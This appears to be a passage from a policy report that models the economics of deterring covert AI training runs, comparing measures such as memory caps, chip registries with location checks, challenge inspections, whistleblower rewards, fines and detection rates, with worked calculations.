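In the earlier example, the firm's declared run costs $100 million. Evasion gains it $400 million but carries a 25 percent chance of losing $900 million, so the break-even premium is 2.75x. If the firm uses a single hidden site and buys chips at a markup, at an actual premium of 1.6x, it expects to come out $115 million ahead. The table shows the effect of strengthening each of the four measures by a tenth (own calculations).

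| Change | Break-even premium | Expected profit from evading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75x | $115 million |
| Secrecy costs a tenth more | 2.75x | $109 million |
| Chance of detection rises from 25 to 27.5% | 2.53x | $92.5 million |
| Loss if caught rises to $990 million | 2.53x | $92.5 million |
| Gain from evading falls to $360 million | 2.35x | $75 million |

Raising the cost of secrecy moves the actual premium toward the break-even premium, which does not change. For the same percentage change, reducing the gain has the largest effect whenever evasion is profitable, because the gain is then larger than the cost of secrecy and the expected penalty combined. But cutting the gain by a tenth may be much harder than increasing detection by a tenth.

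### A memory limit on unregistered clusters

The draft treaty originally defined a reportable cluster only by its computing power, with a cap of 16 H100e. Rahman recommends also capping accelerator memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, and MIRI has added this cap to the draft's definition. The memory cap reduces the largest model that fits on an unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader must either train a model that is too small for its computing budget or split a larger one between nodes, which wastes computation.

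Rahman's May 2026 paper finds that the limit requires about five times as many nodes for an equally good model and raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly 50 percent. The cost rises less than the number of nodes because each node is smaller. MIRI wrote in its April summary that the limit "nearly doubles the cost" of frontier-scale models. The two figures may refer to runs of different sizes, and the May figure is safer to use for 10^25 FLOP.

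A 50 percent increase in hardware would raise the middle premium for this run from 6.7x to about 10x, an increase of about $37 million. For a firm with $900 million at stake, that is equivalent to raising the chance of detection by four percentage points (own calculations). The limit would place little burden on lawful users, since ordinary research workstations and standard servers with eight H100s have at most 640 gigabytes.

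The memory limit doesn't affect a single hidden site, which already far exceeds the cap on computing power. Tighter control of chip sales affects both designs. At the 5.5x markup dealers in China quoted in late 2026, the premium for a single site would be 3.9x, well above the firm's break-even premium of 2.75x.

Capping internet speeds would raise the cost of secret training the most. But the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second, so a cap low enough to hinder evaders would hurt nearly everyone. Rahman calls this burden extreme and advises against a cap.

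### Registries, inspections and rewards for informants

The next table gives Rahman's ratings of six measures against dispersed training. They are one researcher's judgments and don't translate into probabilities.

| Measure | Against firms and other non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
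| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on connection speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Under a chip registry, owners must report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. A registry works especially well against dispersed training, which needs more chips than training on a single cluster. But it would start with a large gap, because Epoch AI has traced only about 78 percent of the world's leading AI chips to their owners (own calculation).

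Location checks would let an authority test the registry's entries. A server at a known place sends a chip an encrypted challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away (own calculation). If many chips stopped answering, that would also be a warning. Most chips in use lack the necessary firmware, so the checks would become more useful as those chips wear out.

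The United States may soon require something similar for exports. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that someone tracks the location of exported AI chips or keeps checking buyers' inventories (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Foster plans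 to propose a stricter law next year under which advanced chips would need a license to operate.

The Chip Security Act would make smuggling harder, but it wouldn't reveal a covert training run on chips that never leave the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March lists "periodic" inspections as one of several options. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections have to be random or come at very short notice to find anything.

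Challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site on short notice, meet that condition. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear facilities on short notice up to 18 times a year. The value of challenge inspections depends on how good the list of suspected sites is. If one hidden site is among 500 unexplained industrial buildings, 18 random visits have a 3.6 percent chance of finding it. If other intelligence narrows the list to 50, the chance rises to 36 percent (own calculations). Against a dispersed network, Rahman recommends inspecting many suspected nodes at once, because the training run can survive the loss of a few.

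Rewards give informants a reason to supply that intelligence. Most proposals are modeled on an SEC program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million.

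The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar program for violations of export law, with the same rewards of 10 to 30 percent (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). A House committee approved one version by 43 votes to 1 in April (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), and the Senate passed its own on 20 May (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The bill was still pending in the House in June, and Faisal doesn't list it among the three chip bills joining the defense bill. It wouldn't reward someone who reported a hidden run on lawfully bought chips, but Rahman suggests a parallel program for unauthorized training.

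Because these rewards are a percentage of the penalty, a low fine weakens detection as well as punishment by giving informants less reason to report. The maximum civil penalty for smuggling the 3,200 chips in the earlier example is $200 million, which would give an informant $20 million to $60 million. The same percentages of California's $1 million maximum would give $100,000 to $300,000, less than a year's pay for the researchers assumed earlier (own calculations).

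Whistleblower programs are harder to use against states, because a program run by one country can't easily protect or even contact insiders in another. Rahman rates them low against states for this reason. Besides whistleblower programs, Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing staff and using intelligence agencies, but they consider the effectiveness of all three methods unclear.

### How small chances add up

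Suppose each person who knows about a covert run has a yearly chance r of exposing it, deliberately or by accident. If n people know for t years and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^(n × t)

The same formula works for sites. The table applies it to a two-year project (own calculations). Two of its rows use the number of contributors that Baker and colleagues counted in the published reports on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The reports' contributor lists probably leave out many others who would notice something, such as the people who build and maintain the data centers.

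| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance per year | Each has a 1% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 18% | 87% |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 44% | 99.7% |
| 1,254 (Gemini) | 92% | Over 99.9% |

The formula also shows why the memory limit matters more than its cost suggests. At the earlier risk of 1 percent per node per year, five times as many nodes raise the chance of at least one discovery in two years from about 50 to 97 percent. With that many nodes, the first discovery comes within five months half of the time (own calculations). The timing matters because, as Wasil and colleagues argue, a warning has to come before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

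These percentages are probably too high, because the chances that each person leaks aren't independent. The same employer picks everyone on the project, and the same rules and threats keep them quiet. Suppose a project employs 100 people for two years, and the average risk that a person leaks is 1 percent per year. If that risk is the same in every project, 87 percent of projects are exposed. If the risk is 2 percent per person in half of projects and zero in the rest, the average is still 1 percent, but only 49 percent are exposed. If it is 10 percent in one project in ten and zero in the rest, 10 percent are exposed (own calculations). An authority that has seen only careless evaders could badly overestimate its chance of catching a disciplined one.

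A small, well-vetted team lowers both n and r. Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to reduce how many people it takes to develop a model, which would weaken every method that relies on staff. They think some people will still have to manage the project and maintain the hardware, so a dispersed network would probably have more potential informants than a single site.

Discovering one node may also lead to the discovery of the others. This increases the evader's loss after the first discovery without making that discovery more likely.

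### Doubling the fine or doubling detection

In the break-even formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, because the formula uses only their product. The effects differ if the authority can also confiscate the model from a firm it catches. The table assumes a loss of $100 million, not counting the model, and a 25 percent chance of detection (own calculations).

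| Change | Break-even premium if the firm keeps its gain | If it loses the gain when caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75x | 3.75x |
| Loss doubled to $200 million | 4.5x | 3.5x |
| Detection doubled to 50% | 4.5x | 2.5x |

In the last column, doubling the detection rate is five times as effective as doubling the fine, because it also doubles the chance that the firm ends up without its $400 million gain. But a legislature can double a fine at almost no cost, while doubling the detection rate takes inspectors, registries and years of work. Under Gary Becker's model of crime, high fines with little policing are therefore the better choice, at least until the fine exceeds what offenders can pay.

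California could set its $1 million fine much higher before reaching that point. If a firm saves $5 million by not filing its documents, the $10 million maximum that lawmakers originally considered would deter it at a detection rate above 50 percent. At a 25 percent rate, the fine would have to exceed $20 million (own calculations). The AI Act's fines for large companies are already high, so more detection would add more deterrence than higher fines.

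In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research on ordinary crime and found much more consistent evidence of deterrence from the likelihood of punishment than from its severity. The chance of being caught was the important part of that likelihood. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost.

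Most of this evidence concerns offenses such as theft and assault, which people often commit on impulse. A company that spends a year planning a hidden run with its lawyers might take a large fine more seriously than a burglar takes a long sentence. A risk-averse executive should also give more weight to severity, as the earlier calculation with logarithmic utility showed. But the severity of a fine for hiding a training run is only theoretical until an authority has imposed one, and a single well-publicized case might change executives' estimates more than a higher maximum fine would.

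### The covert-adversary argument

The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied a similar problem in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Cryptographers traditionally assumed either that participants follow the rules or that they will do anything to break them. Aumann and Lindell added a participant who cheats only if it probably won't be caught. Against this opponent, a system doesn't have to make cheating impossible. It has to catch cheating often enough that

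chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

This is the break-even condition for a firm whose secrecy costs nothing. In the running example, the chance of detection has to exceed 44 percent ($400 million divided by $900 million, own calculation).

Applying this argument to AI makes verification much cheaper, because inspectors at a registered data center would only have to examine a random sample of its chips' work that the operator can't predict. They would need to find only one trace of a forbidden run to expose it. If the run left traces in 500 work records and inspectors checked 1 percent of all records, they would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one (own calculation).

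Each detection method can also be less reliable when several are used together. If six independent methods each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88 percent chance. Baker and colleagues describe six such layers, which they call "largely independent". Three monitor chips and three rely on people. The chip-monitoring layers still need considerable research, and without them the other three would have only a 66 percent chance of catching a violation (own calculations). Those three may also fail together, for the same reasons that employees do.

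False alarms are the main objection to the argument. When a record doesn't match what the operator declared, the cause may be cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip. If inspectors flag 45 percent of cheaters but also 5 percent of honest operators, and one operator in a hundred cheats, only about 8 percent of flagged operators will have cheated (own calculation).

An authority that punished every alarm would also punish honest firms, which gives them less reason to stay honest. What deters a firm is the extra risk that comes from cheating:

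expected penalty for cheating = (chance of an alarm if it cheats − chance if it doesn't) × loss

With a 45 percent chance of detection and no false alarms, the firm's break-even premium is 0.95x, so evasion never pays. A 5 percent false-alarm rate raises the break-even premium to 1.4x, which makes a single hidden site with ordinary chips worthwhile again, at 1.16x. If the authority instead acts only on proof, and can prove only half of the genuine cases, the break-even premium is about 3x (own calculations).

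A false alarm could end an agreement between two states even though both were keeping it, and a state that was cheating could hope its rival would dismiss a real alarm as a malfunction. The two sides can reduce both risks by testing the equipment for common errors before they rely on it, and by agreeing in advance how to investigate an unexplained record and reach a conclusion. They would still have to trust that conclusion, which is a political problem that better equipment doesn't solve.

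### Making declaration cheap and worthwhile

Monitoring equipment should cost a declared developer very little. In a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that verification would add "maybe 0.1–1%" to the cost of each new data center. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion worldwide. For Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, which costs $38 billion up front, 0.1 to 1 percent is $38 million to $380 million. At the same percentage, the developer of a $100 million run would pay at most $1 million (own calculations). The estimate comes from a group that advocates such a system, and engineers haven't yet built or stress-tested many of its parts. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, declaring would add less to the cost than the cheapest hidden site, which adds 16 percent.

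Other parts of declaring could cost more than the equipment. Opening a site three months late costs about 1.8 percent of its value, according to the Carnegie study's figures for a 100-megawatt data center. Inspections may also expose trade secrets. If a developer sees a 1 percent chance that inspectors will leak a model worth $1 billion, its expected loss is $10 million (own calculations). Fast permits and strong confidentiality might therefore encourage more developers to declare than cheaper equipment would.

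The gain from evading depends most on what the law allows a declared developer to do. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute makes a model worth $200 million more, and the firm wants to train at 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how the limit on declared runs changes the firm's decision, with the other figures as before. The values are invented, and the results are this report's own calculations.

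| Limit on declared runs | Gain from evading | Break-even premium at 25% detection | Detection needed if secrecy costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $200 million | Below 1x | 22% |
| 10^24 FLOP | $400 million | 2.75x | 44% |
| 10^23 FLOP | $600 million | 4.75x | 67% |

Each tenfold tightening of the limit adds 2x to the premium the firm is willing to pay. The effect is smaller than in this example if a strict treaty also deters some customers from buying the model. It can be larger if the forbidden model would give its owner a lead over everyone who obeys the treaty.

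Plan A reduces the gain from secret training by letting declared AI keep improving, and a treaty that stops declared training loses this advantage. Supporters of such a treaty may still be right that the danger requires a low limit, but then the treaty needs detection good enough to deter secret training that offers a much larger gain.
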